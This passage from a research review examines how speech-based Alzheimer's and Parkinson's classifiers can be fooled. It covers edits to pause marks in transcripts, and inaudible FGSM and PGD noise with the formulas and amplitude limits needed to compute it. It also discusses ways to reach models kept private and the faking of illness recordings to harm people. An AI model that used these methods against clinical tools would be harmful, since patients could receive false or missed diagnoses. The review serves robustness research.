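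Other teams have found that the examiner's speech can reveal the diagnosis. *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025) reports a significant amount of dementia-related information in what interviewers said. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, 2026) removed the examiner's speech from the Pitt recordings before testing their models, because examiners prompt impaired speakers more often. A classifier given both voices can therefore change its prediction for a patient because of the examiner's behavior.

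The search also tended to edit places where the speech recogniser had produced nonsense, such as "othing tote [pause] ofor" and "gon as [pause] aa itre". BERT learned from correctly spelled text, so it has little basis for interpreting such strings, and the researchers suspect it gives them too much weight. The evidence for this comes from very few people. Several of these contexts have a count of exactly ten, probably because the search edited one recording in the same place for all ten models.

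### Training on edited transcripts

To learn more about the model, the team also trained WavBERT on a mix of original and altered transcripts. They made the altered ones by running the same search on the training transcripts for up to 20 steps, and kept the original labels. They expected accuracy to fall, because the altered patients' transcripts had lost typical signs of illness and the altered healthy ones had gained them.

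The researchers then reversed the procedure, using the search to choose the edits that most raised the score for the true label. These edits made each transcript look more typical of its own group, whether patients or healthy speakers. The researchers expected this to make the classifier more accurate.

Accuracy fell slightly in both cases, but neither drop was significant. The researchers took this as a sign that WavBERT has only a limited understanding of pauses. The reversed training may also have failed to help because the edits exaggerated the difference between the two groups in the training set, while the test transcripts contained only ordinary pauses. Anything the model learned from the exaggeration may therefore have been of little use.

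Adversarial training is usually used to defend models against attacks, but this experiment did not test that use. The paper reports how the retrained models performed on test transcripts but gives no results for attacking them again, so it is unknown whether they became harder to fool.

### No one has yet edited single pauses in the sound

The attack on WavBERT changed only the punctuation that marks pauses, not the audio, and no listener judged whether the new pauses would sound natural. The design is still in use. Li and colleagues included BERT with pause marks among the models they compared in 2026, but they did not attack it.

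As of December 2026, no published study appears to have edited single pauses in recordings and measured how a dementia classifier responds. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues reviewed how researchers interpret these detectors. They described methods that estimate the importance of each feature or word and mentioned no pause edits. In one condition of their own experiments on audio-language models, they added a transcript that included pauses, filler sounds, word fragments and unintelligible stretches, so any difference from a clean transcript can't be attributed to pauses alone.

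The closest work on sound comes from privacy research. *ClaritySpeech* (Woszczyk, Aloufi and Demetriou, 2025) describes a system meant to stop employers, banks or criminals from detecting dementia in a person's voice. The system transcribes a sentence, rewrites it to remove signs of dementia, and reads the new text aloud in a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice. On segments from ADReSS, the average number of pauses fell from 1.66 to 0.69 with manual transcripts and to 0.60 with automatic ones. The average F1 of several detectors fell from 0.70 to 0.59.

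Much of that loss disappeared when the detectors were also trained on the synthetic speech. These detectors reached 0.65, while those trained only on original speech fell to 0.49. The WavBERT study did not test retrained classifiers on altered speech.

It is hard to say how much the missing pauses contributed. When Woszczyk and colleagues synthesised the transcribed words without rewriting them, the average F1 was 0.62, so changing the words can't explain the whole effect. But the synthetic voice differed from the original in pitch and loudness as well as pauses. On ADReSSo, the pauses became fewer but about a fifth longer on average, which makes their effect even harder to isolate.

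Other researchers have removed silence altogether. In *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models*, when the task was to separate two groups, a classifier trained on speech and silence had an AUC 10–15% higher than one trained on speech alone. When the task included a third group, people with mild cognitive impairment, the gain was at most 2%. This is evidence that silence contains useful information, but we can't infer much from it about the effect of an edit, because the researchers trained a new model for each condition and an attacker has to fool an existing one.

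### What an edit to the sound would have to do

To reproduce the WavBERT attack with audio, an attacker would first have to change the number of blanks that the recogniser outputs between two words. Suppose a full stop requires 30 blanks and the gap after "is" has 10. At 0.02 seconds per blank, the attacker would need to insert about 0.4 seconds of silence to add a full stop there. To delete a full stop, the attacker would need to cut silence until the gap had fewer than 30 blanks.

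Edits that count the same in a transcript can require very different changes to the audio. The search could insert a full stop between any two words as a single edit, whether the speaker had nearly paused there or had run the words together. With the cut-offs in *Leveraging Prompt Learning and Pause Encoding for Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, a 0.48-second pause needs only a slight stretch to get the next mark. Two words with no gap between them need half a second of added silence to get that mark, and two seconds to get the mark for the longest pauses. A realistic attack would limit the total time added or removed, and might then have to skip the most damaging positions.

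Pu and Zhang use much finer steps, so even a very short edit changes the input. No one has attacked their system, so it is not known whether such an edit also changes its answer.

The edit would also have to leave the transcribed words unchanged. A speech recogniser uses the surrounding sound to identify each word, so a new silence after "is" could change how it transcribes "washing" as well as add a full stop. The score might then change because of the word, and the experiment would not show the effect of the pause.

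The sound used to fill an added pause also matters. A real pause contains background noise from the room, so a listener would notice pure digital silence, and the software might detect it too. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) joined up the parts of the original Pitt recordings without speech, trained wav2vec 2.0 on them alone and got 98.9% accuracy. Removing steady background noise and evening out the volume reduced this to 63.1%, which suggests that patients and controls had been recorded in different conditions.

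On ADReSSo, whose organisers had already cleaned the audio, a classifier given only silence scored 61.3%, which is much closer to guessing. Other collections may still have the same problem as the original Pitt recordings. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) examined five sets of recordings used to detect depression, Parkinson's disease, stuttering and dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech. Classifiers given only silence often did as well as those given the full audio, or better.

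Silence pasted in from another recording brings that recording's background noise with it, which could change the result and lead a tester to wrongly blame the longer pause. Copying the silence from elsewhere in the same recording would reduce this risk. The noise affects WavBERT only if it changes the speech recogniser's output, but a classifier that works directly on the sound receives the noise along with the pause.

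## Can inaudible noise reverse the result?

A classifier that works directly on sound takes in thousands of numbers for every second of speech. An attacker can change each number very slightly, and together the changes can produce a different label. Amiri and Kodrasi showed this for Parkinson's disease, where noise with about a thousandth of the amplitude of the speech reduced the accuracy of two classifiers to below 50%. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published the same kind of attack on an Alzheimer's speech classifier, so the concern about Alzheimer's detection is based on what its classifiers have in common with those for Parkinson's.

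### How an attacker computes the noise

At 16,000 samples per second, a five-second sentence is a list of 80,000 numbers, usually between −1 and 1. For each number, the attacker needs to know whether raising or lowering it would make the classifier's answer more wrong. Testing them one at a time would take 80,000 runs of the model. An attacker who has the model's internals can get all the answers at once with backpropagation, which developers use in training to calculate how to adjust the model's weights to reduce the error. The attacker leaves the weights unchanged and calculates how to adjust the recording to increase the error.

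This calculation produces the gradient, a list with one entry per sample. A positive entry means that raising the sample increases the error, and a negative entry means that lowering it does. The fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced for images, uses the gradient once:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

As before, x is the recording, y is its true label, f is the classifier, L measures how wrong the output is, and δ is the noise. ∇ₓ L is the gradient, ε is the most that any sample may change, and "sign" replaces each entry with +1 or −1. If the gradient for three samples is 4, −0.2 and 7, and ε is 0.00005, the noise is +0.00005, −0.00005 and +0.00005. The method uses only the signs of the entries, not their sizes, because the limit applies to each sample separately, so the attacker can change every sample by the full ε.

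For small changes, the error grows by about ε times the sum of the entries' sizes, because each sample's change increases it. Random changes mostly cancel out. If all 80,000 entries were the same size, the computed noise would have about 283 times (the square root of 80,000) the effect of typical random noise.

In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, noise made with the fast gradient sign method changed 6.9% of a tumour classifier's labels for brain scans at the smallest of three noise levels, 56.7% at the middle one and 74.3% at the largest. Random noise of the same size changed none. A classifier can therefore pass a test with random noise and still be easy to attack. It can also be highly confident in its wrong labels. One image classifier in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

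A single step can go wrong because the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the original recording. Once the recording has changed, the best direction may have changed too. Projected gradient descent, which researchers usually trace to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), therefore takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

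δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + a · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + δₖ), y)) )

Here δₖ is the noise after k steps and a is the size of one step. The projection Π moves any sample that exceeds the limit back to the limit. With a limit of 0.00005, for example, a sample of 0.00006 becomes 0.00005. Amiri and Kodrasi took ten steps, starting from no noise.

### How faint is noise at 60 dB?

The attacker limits the change to each sample, whereas the SNR compares the noise with the speech over the whole recording:

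SNR = 20 · log₁₀( √(Σxₙ²) / √(Σδₙ²) )

The sums run over all N samples. At 60 dB, the fraction inside the logarithm is 10^(60/20) = 1,000, so the noise has a thousandth of the speech's amplitude and a millionth of its power.

A limit on each sample can guarantee a chosen SNR. If no sample of the noise exceeds ε, then √(Σδₙ²) is at most ε√N. Let R be the root-mean-square level of the recording, a kind of average amplitude, so that √(Σxₙ²) equals R√N. The √N cancels, and the SNR is at least 20 · log₁₀(R/ε). To guarantee an SNR of S decibels, the attacker therefore sets

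ε = R · 10^(−S/20)

The table applies this to a hypothetical recording with an ordinary R of 0.05. The last column gives the limit in steps of the usual 16-bit audio format, which stores each sample as one of 65,536 values.

| SNR | Noise amplitude compared with speech | Limit per sample (ε) | In 16-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1/10 | 0.005 | 164 |
| 40 dB | 1/100 | 0.0005 | 16 |
| 60 dB | 1/1,000 | 0.00005 | 1.6 |
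| 80 dB | 1/10,000 | 0.000005 | 0.16 |

At 60 dB, the attacker can change each sample by only one or two of the smallest steps that an ordinary 16-bit audio file can store. At 80 dB, saving the recording in that format would round the noise away, so the attack would work only if someone fed the unrounded samples straight into the model.

Amiri and Kodrasi print a different limit, ε = (1/N) · 10^(−S/20), which depends on the number of samples, N, but not on the level of the speech. For a half-second clip, N is 8,000, and the printed limit at an SNR of 60 dB is 0.000000125. That is 400 times smaller than the limit in the table, and would put the noise about 112 dB below the speech. The printed limit also shrinks as the recording gets longer, although keeping the same SNR doesn't require this.

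The formula is probably a misprint, because the paper's plots show the noise roughly 60 dB below the speech. *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which Amiri and Kodrasi cite for the limit, links SNR to the total size of the noise, √(Σδₙ²), as the derivation above does. If Amiri and Kodrasi did use the printed formula, the noise was even fainter than they reported and the classifiers were more fragile. It would be safer for anyone repeating the experiment to measure the SNR of the finished noise than to rely on the formula.

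### The test on Parkinson's recordings

Amiri and Kodrasi describe their study as the first to attack classifiers of disordered speech in this way. They used recordings of 50 patients and 50 healthy speakers, with men and women balanced in each group. Each person spoke ten Spanish sentences and a short text chosen to cover the sounds of the language, for an average of 55 seconds per person.

One of the two classifiers was a convolutional network, a design first developed for images. It cut the speech into half-second clips and turned each into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. Two layers of filters then detected patterns in the picture. The other classifier ran each whole utterance through wav2vec 2.0, averaged the tenth layer's output over time, and passed the resulting 768 numbers to a small two-layer network. The team trained only this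 small network and used wav2vec 2.0 as released.

Each classifier labelled a speaker by averaging its probabilities over all of that person's clips or utterances. The team used ten-fold cross-validation, with no speaker in both the training and test data, and repeated the training from five random starting points. On unaltered recordings, the convolutional network labelled 76.6% of speakers correctly and the wav2vec 2.0 classifier 82.6%.

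The team then attacked the test recordings with limits from 0 to 100 dB, in steps of 10. At 60 dB, both classifiers scored below 50%. A classifier with no useful information would score about 50% by guessing, so the noise must have pushed speakers towards the wrong label. With 100 speakers, the attack must have reversed at least 27 of the convolutional network's correct labels and at least 33 of wav2vec 2.0's. A perfect attack would reduce accuracy to zero. The convolutional network remained highly vulnerable even after training on attacked or noisy recordings.

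The wav2vec 2.0 classifier held up better than the convolutional network as the noise grew. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), a comparison of speech recognisers, also found the wav2vec family the most resistant to computed noise, though it was mediocre against ordinary noise. But a model can also look resistant because its gradient is hard for an attacker to use. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four programs that remove background noise from speech. The most resistant program was protected by unstable gradients, which often grew to 10³⁰ or more and disrupted the attacker's calculation. Amiri and Kodrasi's attack was also short, at ten steps, and a longer one might have narrowed the gap between their two classifiers.

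The convolutional network's half-second clips start every quarter of a second, so most moments of speech fall into two clips. If the team computed the noise for each clip separately, the same moment could have received two different noises, and no single audio file could contain both. A real attacker would need one noise that works for both clips, which is harder to find. The team does not explain how it handled the overlap. The wav2vec 2.0 classifier processed whole utterances, so its result doesn't have this problem.

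### Could anyone hear the noise?

Amiri and Kodrasi checked whether the noise was perceptible using four measures rather than human listeners. Engineers commonly use these measures to judge noise-removal software, and each compares an altered recording with the original. STOI estimates how intelligible the speech is, and PESQ estimates how a listener would rate its quality. Cepstral distance compares the overall shape of the two sounds' spectra. Frequency-weighted segmental SNR calculates the signal-to-noise ratio in short stretches and separate frequency bands. A recording with no perceptible change would score 1 on STOI, 4.6 on PESQ, 0 dB on cepstral distance and 35 dB on segmental SNR. By all four measures, the noise was imperceptible at 60 dB and above.

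These measures are a reasonable guide to whether the noise is audible, but they may not be sensitive enough to be conclusive. Two identical recordings have an infinite SNR, but the segmental measure has a maximum of 35 dB, so it does not reflect improvements beyond that point.

The noise would also probably be too quiet to notice. Normal conversation is about 60 dB above the faintest sound that a young, healthy person can hear. If someone played a recording at that volume, noise at an SNR of 60 dB would be at about the limit of hearing, and the hum of the room or the recording itself would usually cover it. A listener who turned the volume up during a long pause would be more likely to hear it.

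Schwarzer and colleagues ran a listening test with 15 audio and multimedia researchers. Participants compared 12 pairs of five-second clips, each an original and an attacked version, and had to match a third clip to one of the two. They were right 59% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, although some people did better than others. The test shows that noise can disable a speech model while most experts struggle to hear it. It does not directly confirm that Amiri and Kodrasi's noise is inaudible, because Schwarzer's team had shaped their noise so that louder parts of the speech would mask it.

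### Why the noise is strongest at high frequencies

Speech has most of its energy at low frequencies, but the noise Amiri and Kodrasi computed at 60 dB had more energy at high frequencies than at low ones for both classifiers. Because the attack follows the gradient, the noise should be strongest where the classifier is most sensitive. Amiri and Kodrasi conclude that the classifiers tend to learn irrelevant features from the high frequencies.

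Background noise in the training recordings is one possible source of such features. Amiri and Kodrasi (2024) point out in *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection* that widely used collections contain different background noise in the recordings of patients and healthy speakers, so classifiers often learn to recognise the noise instead of the disorder. There is less speech to cover this noise at high frequencies. Classifiers trained on the original Pitt recordings may have the same weakness, since Liu, Feng and colleagues could identify patients well from the silences alone.

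However, the way the convolutional network prepares the sound may explain part of the pattern. The network takes the logarithm of the energy at each frequency, which magnifies changes to small numbers. Adding 0.001 to a strong component of size 1 changes its logarithm by about 0.001, but adding it to a weak component of size 0.01 changes the logarithm by about 0.095, or 95 times as much. A small change to the weak high frequencies can therefore have a large effect on the network's input, even if the network gives those frequencies no special weight. This explanation does not apply to wav2vec 2.0, which takes in the waveform itself.

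Removing the high frequencies from recordings and retraining the classifiers would help distinguish between these explanations. If accuracy on clean speech stayed the same, the high frequencies were providing little useful information about the disease.

### Attacks on detectors of voice disorders

In *Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning-Based Voice Disorder Detection Systems*, Perelli, Panzino and colleagues (2024) reported attacks on six programs that detect problems such as polyps, cysts and paralysis of the vocal folds. Each program divided a recording into short overlapping snippets and assigned the label that most of the snippets received. The team used two sets of recordings, one with 200 lasting one to three seconds each and another with 520 in which people held the vowel "a". Half the recordings in each set came from people with a disorder.

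The team only tried to make healthy people appear ill, so the study doesn't show whether the same methods could hide a disorder. They used only recordings of healthy people that the detectors had classified correctly. They were thinking of someone who fakes evidence of illness to make another person lose a job, raise that person's insurance premiums or damage their reputation.

Two of the attacks required no knowledge of the detector. One added a steady tone of 50 to 150 Hz. The detectors recognised 70–90% of healthy recordings as healthy without the tone, and fewer than 40% with the loudest tones. The tone's volume mattered much more than its frequency. But these tones had amplitudes of 0.2 to 0.9, and the researchers describe the upper end as a significant disturbance. If the file's maximum amplitude is 1, even the quietest tone was 4,000 times the limit for 60 dB noise in the table above.

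The other attack lowered the pitch of the voice by five semitones, which would take a 200 Hz voice down to about 150 Hz. Every detector did worse, but by less than with the tones. The size of the shift made little difference, except at one semitone. Perelli and colleagues chose five semitones to keep the recording close to the original, but a listener who knew the speaker would probably notice the change. The result matters more for everyday reliability, since a person's pitch also varies naturally.

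With full access to the detectors, the team used both gradient methods. Noise with an ε of 0.001 was enough to fool them, especially those based on MobileNet, a compact network first trained on photographs. Simpler convolutional networks were more robust. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures or an SNR, so they are hard to compare with Amiri and Kodrasi's.

At an ε of 0.1, where the noise was severe, projected gradient descent pushed nearly all the scores towards "disorder", as intended, but the fast gradient sign method pushed them towards "healthy". Louder noise therefore does not always make an attack stronger. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, and at this ε the step was probably so large that it went past the region where the gradient was a useful guide.

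### What carries over to Alzheimer's classifiers

The wav2vec 2.0 result is the most relevant because many Alzheimer's classifiers have nearly the same structure. Kopar and colleagues also averaged the output of a ready-made speech network over time and trained a small classifier on the average. An attacker could calculate a gradient through every part of that system. The network learned to represent speech before anyone used it to detect disease, so the system probably has the same sensitivity to tiny changes in the waveform.

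The small training sets are a problem here too. ADReSSo has 166 training recordings, and Amiri and Kodrasi had 100 speakers. With so few people, a classifier can easily learn accidental differences between the groups, and an attacker can exploit those differences without changing any real sign of illness. Amiri and Kodrasi suggest that small collections may be one reason their classifiers were so hard to protect.

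Parkinson's, however, changes the sound of the voice itself by impairing control of the muscles used in speaking, while Alzheimer's mainly changes which words people choose and where they hesitate. Faint noise can't lengthen a pause or replace a word, so a classifier that relied only on pauses and word choice might be harder to mislead. But the experiments with silence suggest that classifiers often learn something else.

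The speaking tasks differ too. Amiri and Kodrasi's speakers all said the same Spanish sentences, so a classifier had little besides the voice to use. Descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture vary in wording and length, and most of the benchmark recordings are in English. Many of the best Alzheimer's classifiers work from transcripts. To mislead one of these, the noise would have to change the speech recogniser's transcript. Because a transcript changes by whole words or marks, the attacker could not calculate a gradient directly from the sound to the label in the usual way.

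The largest practical obstacle for an attacker is getting access to the model. Amiri and Kodrasi's attacker knew every weight in the model and the true diagnosis, but a company that sells a screening tool would normally keep its model private. If the tool uses a public network such as wav2vec 2.0, an attacker can download most of the system, train a substitute for the missing part on a benchmark set, and design the noise to fool this copy. The same noise may not work on the real tool.

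Evidence from other speech software suggests that inaudible noise computed for one program does not easily work on another. Schwarzer and colleagues found that noise computed for one program failed on programs of a different design, and had much less effect even on other versions of the same program. Jin, Su and colleagues got better results against speech recognisers not used to compute the noise, in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025). One of their methods disrupted Whisper's transcription of 60% of the clips, up from 29.5% without their improvement. But the SNR was only 8.8 dB, so the noise had more than a third of the amplitude of the speech. Transfer might be easier when both systems contain the same unmodified wav2vec 2.0, but neither study tested that.

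The attacker would also need the recording before computing the noise. Schwarzer and colleagues looked for a single inaudible noise that would work on many different sentences, but the noise they found did only minor damage. A patient therefore could not expect a prepared sound played during the test to work. The more plausible attacker is someone who can alter the file between recording and analysis.

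### The nearest test on Alzheimer's recordings

Few studies have tested attacks on classifiers of disordered speech. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders*, which Kodrasi co-wrote, calls resistance to these attacks an important research direction, but the only study of them it discusses is by Amiri and Kodrasi. Zhu and colleagues attacked an Alzheimer's classifier, but they did it by altering the pause marks in its input and didn't use gradients.

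The closest work since then comes from privacy research. In *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation*, Kenne, Anaadumba and Alam (2026) added noise to the 552 Cookie Theft recordings in the Pitt corpus. They wanted to stop an eavesdropper's software from transcribing the speech while leaving the signs of dementia in place. They generated the noise with projected gradient descent to mislead wav2vec 2.0 as a speech recogniser, and concentrated it around important words. On the altered recordings, Whisper's word error rate reached 100%.

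The noise was clearly audible, with about 3.8 times the amplitude of the speech for patients and 2.3 times for healthy speakers (average SNRs of −11.6 dB and −7.4 dB). Dementia detection still changed little, with F1 falling from 0.83 to 0.79 when the team combined this noise with further protection of the speaker's identity.

That small drop does not mean that Alzheimer's classifiers can resist an attack, because the noise was not aimed at them and Kenne and colleagues trained them on altered recordings, so they could adapt to it. The noise was also about 4 dB stronger, relative to the speech, in patients' recordings than in healthy speakers' recordings. A classifier could have learned to use that difference as a clue to the diagnosis, in which case the score of 0.79 overstates how much evidence of dementia survived.

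## Do ordinary noise and room echo change the result too?

Ordinary noise, such as the hum of a fan, isn't designed to fool a classifier, so much of its effect on the score should cancel out, as random shifts did in the earlier example. Loud enough noise can still reverse a label. In October 2026, Kopar and colleagues reported that added noise changed 51% of the labels from one version of an Alzheimer's classifier, while echo changed 8%. Neither figure comes from the version that detects the disease best.

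### Sixteen altered copies of each recording

Kopar and colleagues made 16 altered copies of each of the 166 ADReSSo training recordings, eight with noise and eight with echo. Half the noisy copies contained real sounds from a public collection called MUSAN, and half contained Gaussian noise, a computer-generated hiss. The signal-to-noise ratio was 20, 10, 5 or 0 dB. At 0 dB the noise is as strong as the speech, and even at 20 dB a listener would hear the noise easily. The team did not adjust any of the noise to mislead the classifier.

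To add echo, the team used room impulse responses. An impulse response is what a microphone in a particular room picks up after a single sharp click. Software uses it to add delayed, fainter copies of each sound in the speech. Half the responses were measured in real rooms and half were simulated. Reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB, and the simulated rooms had times of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 seconds. A furnished living room is usually near the lower end of that range, and a large room with bare walls is nearer the upper end.

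The team trained the classifier only on unaltered recordings and kept it fixed. They gave it the original and altered versions of recordings it had not trained on, and counted how often its label changed. They did this for the whole recording, the participant's speech alone and the stretches without speech. They also tested three self-supervised speech models (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM) and presented HuBERT as the main case because it was the most accurate.

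This experiment kept the classifier fixed, which makes it closer to clinical use than an earlier one on the same recordings. In *Impact of Environmental Noise on Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Speech*, Novikova (2022) added fifteen everyday sounds, including rain, a vacuum cleaner and a crying baby. Continuous rain significantly changed 90% of 182 voice measurements, while occasional sneezes changed only 10%. But Novikova then trained new classifiers on the noisy recordings, so they could adapt to the noise. A clinic that buys a finished product can't retrain it whenever the background noise changes.

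The evidence for Novikova's conclusion that some noise helps detection is weak. For each of the three types of input, the best average score came from the original recordings. Noisy recordings scored higher only when the comparison used the single best run, and the best result from many runs is partly luck. With a crying baby in the background, for instance, the best F1 using wav2vec 2.0 was 0.735, against 0.720 without noise. Two or three recordings could account for that gap.

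### Where the 51% comes from

HuBERT processes sound in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Kopar and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each layer's output. The effects of noise and echo differed most at the first layer when the input was whole recordings. In that case, computer-generated noise changed 51% of the labels (about 85 of 166), and simulated echo changed 8% (about 13).

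A flip rate of 51% is about what we would see if the labels given to the noisy recordings were unrelated to the original ones. The two groups are nearly equal in size, so a classifier that gave every noisy recording the same label would change about half its answers, and so would one that guessed at random.

However, the first layer is still close to the raw sound, and a developer would have little reason to use it for diagnosis. The classifier worked best at layer 12, where it reached the balanced accuracy of 87% mentioned earlier. The paper plots the flip rates for layer 12 but does not state them in the text. The 51% is a flip rate for the first layer, so it should not be quoted as the failure rate of the best version or as a loss of accuracy.

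Noise changed considerably more labels than echo across the layers, and the flip rate generally rose with the severity of the change. The main exception was the stretches without speech, where noise at 20 dB SNR changed about as many labels as the louder noise at 0 dB. This is probably because the ADReSSo organisers had already removed steady noise from the recordings. The average estimated SNR in the training set was about 77 dB, so adding noise at 20 dB made the background about 57 dB stronger, or roughly 700 times in amplitude. Increasing the noise beyond that may make little further difference.

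The team also measured how much information about noise and echo each layer retained. A linear model could predict the SNR of a whole recording from any layer, explaining about 80% of the variation between recordings. For echo, the figure was about 60% in the early layers and fell sharply in later ones. HuBERT seems to filter out much of the echo by its later layers, which may be one reason echo changed fewer labels.

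### Which way the labels moved

At layer 12, echo mostly changed labels from "Alzheimer's" to "healthy" when the input contained speech. Louder noise moved the scores for speech further towards Alzheimer's. If the same pattern held in a clinic, an echoing room would mainly cause missed cases, and a very noisy one would tend to cause false alarms. Both effects reversed in the stretches without speech, where noise made patients look healthy and echo made healthy people look ill.

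Kopar and colleagues tested whether these shifts were more than random disturbance by comparing their direction with the classifier's weights, the list w in the earlier formula. A shift along w raises the score, and one at right angles to it has no effect. For each of the 48 combinations of alteration and input, the team generated 100 random shifts of the same size. In 44 combinations, the real shift fell outside the central 95% of the random ones. Chance alone would produce two or three such combinations.

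This test is fairly easy to pass because random shifts spread evenly over all of HuBERT's numbers, while real changes to a recording affect many of those numbers together. A change of speaker or microphone might therefore also fall outside the range. The team points out that, with a linear classifier, the alignment describes the change in score and is not separate evidence for it.

### Shifting the network from the inside

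In another experiment, the team left the sound alone and altered HuBERT's internal numbers. For each layer, they subtracted the numbers for the clean recordings from the numbers for the noisy ones and averaged the differences. This gave a single direction that represented "more noise". They then added a step in that direction to recordings they had not used to calculate it:

h′ = h + α · ρ · u

Here h is the layer's output for a clean recording, u is the noise direction, scaled to length 1, and ρ is the typical size of the shift that real noise causes. Setting α to +1 adds the shift, and −1 subtracts it. The altered output then passed through the remaining layers to the fixed classifier at layer 12.

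The effect was largest at layer 9, where the direction for the loudest noise changed 42% of the labels (about 70 of 166). Unlike the 51%, this figure applies to the most accurate classifier, but it is the highest value from a search over layers, and no actual sound produced it. The shift was smaller at layer 9 (64) than at the input to the first layer (83), so its size doesn't explain why layer 9 was the most sensitive.

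Reversing the sign of α almost exactly reversed the change in score (correlation −0.98), so the classifier responds consistently to this direction. However, the internal shift moved most labels from "Alzheimer's" to "healthy", whereas loud noise in the actual sound moved scores towards Alzheimer's. Adding the average shift therefore imitates added noise poorly. Real noise affects each recording differently, and those differences evidently matter to the result.

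Finally, the team fixed all its choices, retrained the classifier on the full training set and ran it once on the 71 test recordings. The effects in the training and test sets agreed closely for all three speech models. The concordance coefficient, which reaches 1 only when the paired values are identical, was between 0.90 and 0.99. This makes it unlikely that the results depend on a few odd training recordings. But the test recordings come from the same corpus and went through the same cleaning, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the results would hold at other clinics. The team also added all the noise and echo by computer after the recordings were made. In a noisy room, people raise their voices and may lose their train of thought, and adding noise to a finished recording doesn't reproduce those changes.

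### How a room can become a sign of disease

This sensitivity may come from how researchers collected the recordings. Suppose they recorded most patients in a clinic with a humming ventilator and most controls in a quiet office. A classifier could then score well by detecting the hum. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. An ordinary test won't reveal the shortcut, because its recordings come from the same two rooms.

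Amiri and Kodrasi deliberately created such a shortcut in their clean Parkinson's recordings. They added one background noise, such as a kitchen, to the healthy speakers' recordings and a similar one, such as a living room, to the patients', both at 20 dB. After training on these recordings, the convolutional network labelled 99.9% of speakers correctly when the test recordings had the same noises, but only 54.1% when they were clean. The wav2vec 2.0 classifier's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 70.3%. With both noises at 40 dB, the gap between noisy and clean tests shrank to about eight points for the convolutional network and one point for wav2vec 2.0.

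The problem also occurs with more than two groups and in tasks unrelated to illness. In *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave each of four emotions its own background noise at 20 dB. A classifier trained on these recordings scored 82.5% when tested with the noise and 44.2% without it, while one trained and tested on clean speech scored 59.3%. Because it relied on the noise, the first classifier learned less from the voice than it otherwise could have.

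The same problem occurs by accident in real collections of recordings. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, found that most dysarthria classifiers did at least as well on the stretches without speech as on the speech. Jouaiti and Ma found that, in a collection of stuttered speech, a classifier using wav2vec 2.0 could identify the recording site from the silences alone, with an F1 of 0.89.

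The most striking case for Alzheimer's is the original Pitt corpus. In the experiment described earlier, Liu, Feng and colleagues detected the diagnosis from its silences alone. They adjusted both wav2vec 2.0 and the classifier on top of it. The table also gives their results for whole recordings and for Mandarin descriptions of the same picture from a hospital in Shanghai.

| Recordings | Accuracy, whole recording | Accuracy, silences only |
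|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise reduction and volume adjustment | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 57.3% |
| Mandarin, after noise reduction and volume adjustment | 80.7% | 58.8% |

Patients' hesitations can't explain the 98.9%, because the ADReSS and ADReSSo recordings come from the same corpus and their silences were far less informative. The result also doesn't depend on a large neural network, since a simpler classifier using a standard set of 6,373 sound measurements got 87.6% from the Pitt silences.

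Liu and colleagues estimated the level of steady background noise at each frequency, suppressed anything below that level, and then scaled each recording to the same maximum volume. This lowered accuracy for whole recordings by 15 points on Pitt but made almost no difference on the Mandarin recordings, so it probably removed the shortcut and left most of the useful speech information intact.

The 63.1% that remained may be no better than guessing. The team used one recording per person, from a pool of 168 patients and 99 controls. If the final set kept that ratio, labelling everyone ill would have scored 63%. ADReSSo's groups, however, are nearly equal in size, so 61.3% suggests that a weak clue remained after the organisers' cleaning.

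Gauder and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets*, found further evidence that the non-speech parts of a recording can contain clues to the diagnosis. They trained small classifiers on these parts of 158 ADReSSo recordings and repeated the training with 50 random seeds. The mean AUC reached 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. On recordings of Spanish speakers from a clinic in Chile, it reached 0.75, but that figure is less certain because it comes from only 34 people.

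The Chilean files show how a bias like this can arise. Before Gauder and colleagues balanced the groups by sex, 16 of the 21 patients and 2 of the 18 controls had recordings with a low sampling rate. Ten controls had files in a compressed format that no patient's file used. The team converted all the files to the same sampling rate, but traces of the original equipment probably remained.

For ADReSSo, they suspect the compression of the original MP3 files, some of which used a constant bit rate and others a variable one. The paper describes this imbalance inconsistently. According to its description of the data, only 16 controls had a constant bit rate, and all the other controls and all the patients had a variable one, but according to its discussion of the results, only controls had a variable bit rate.

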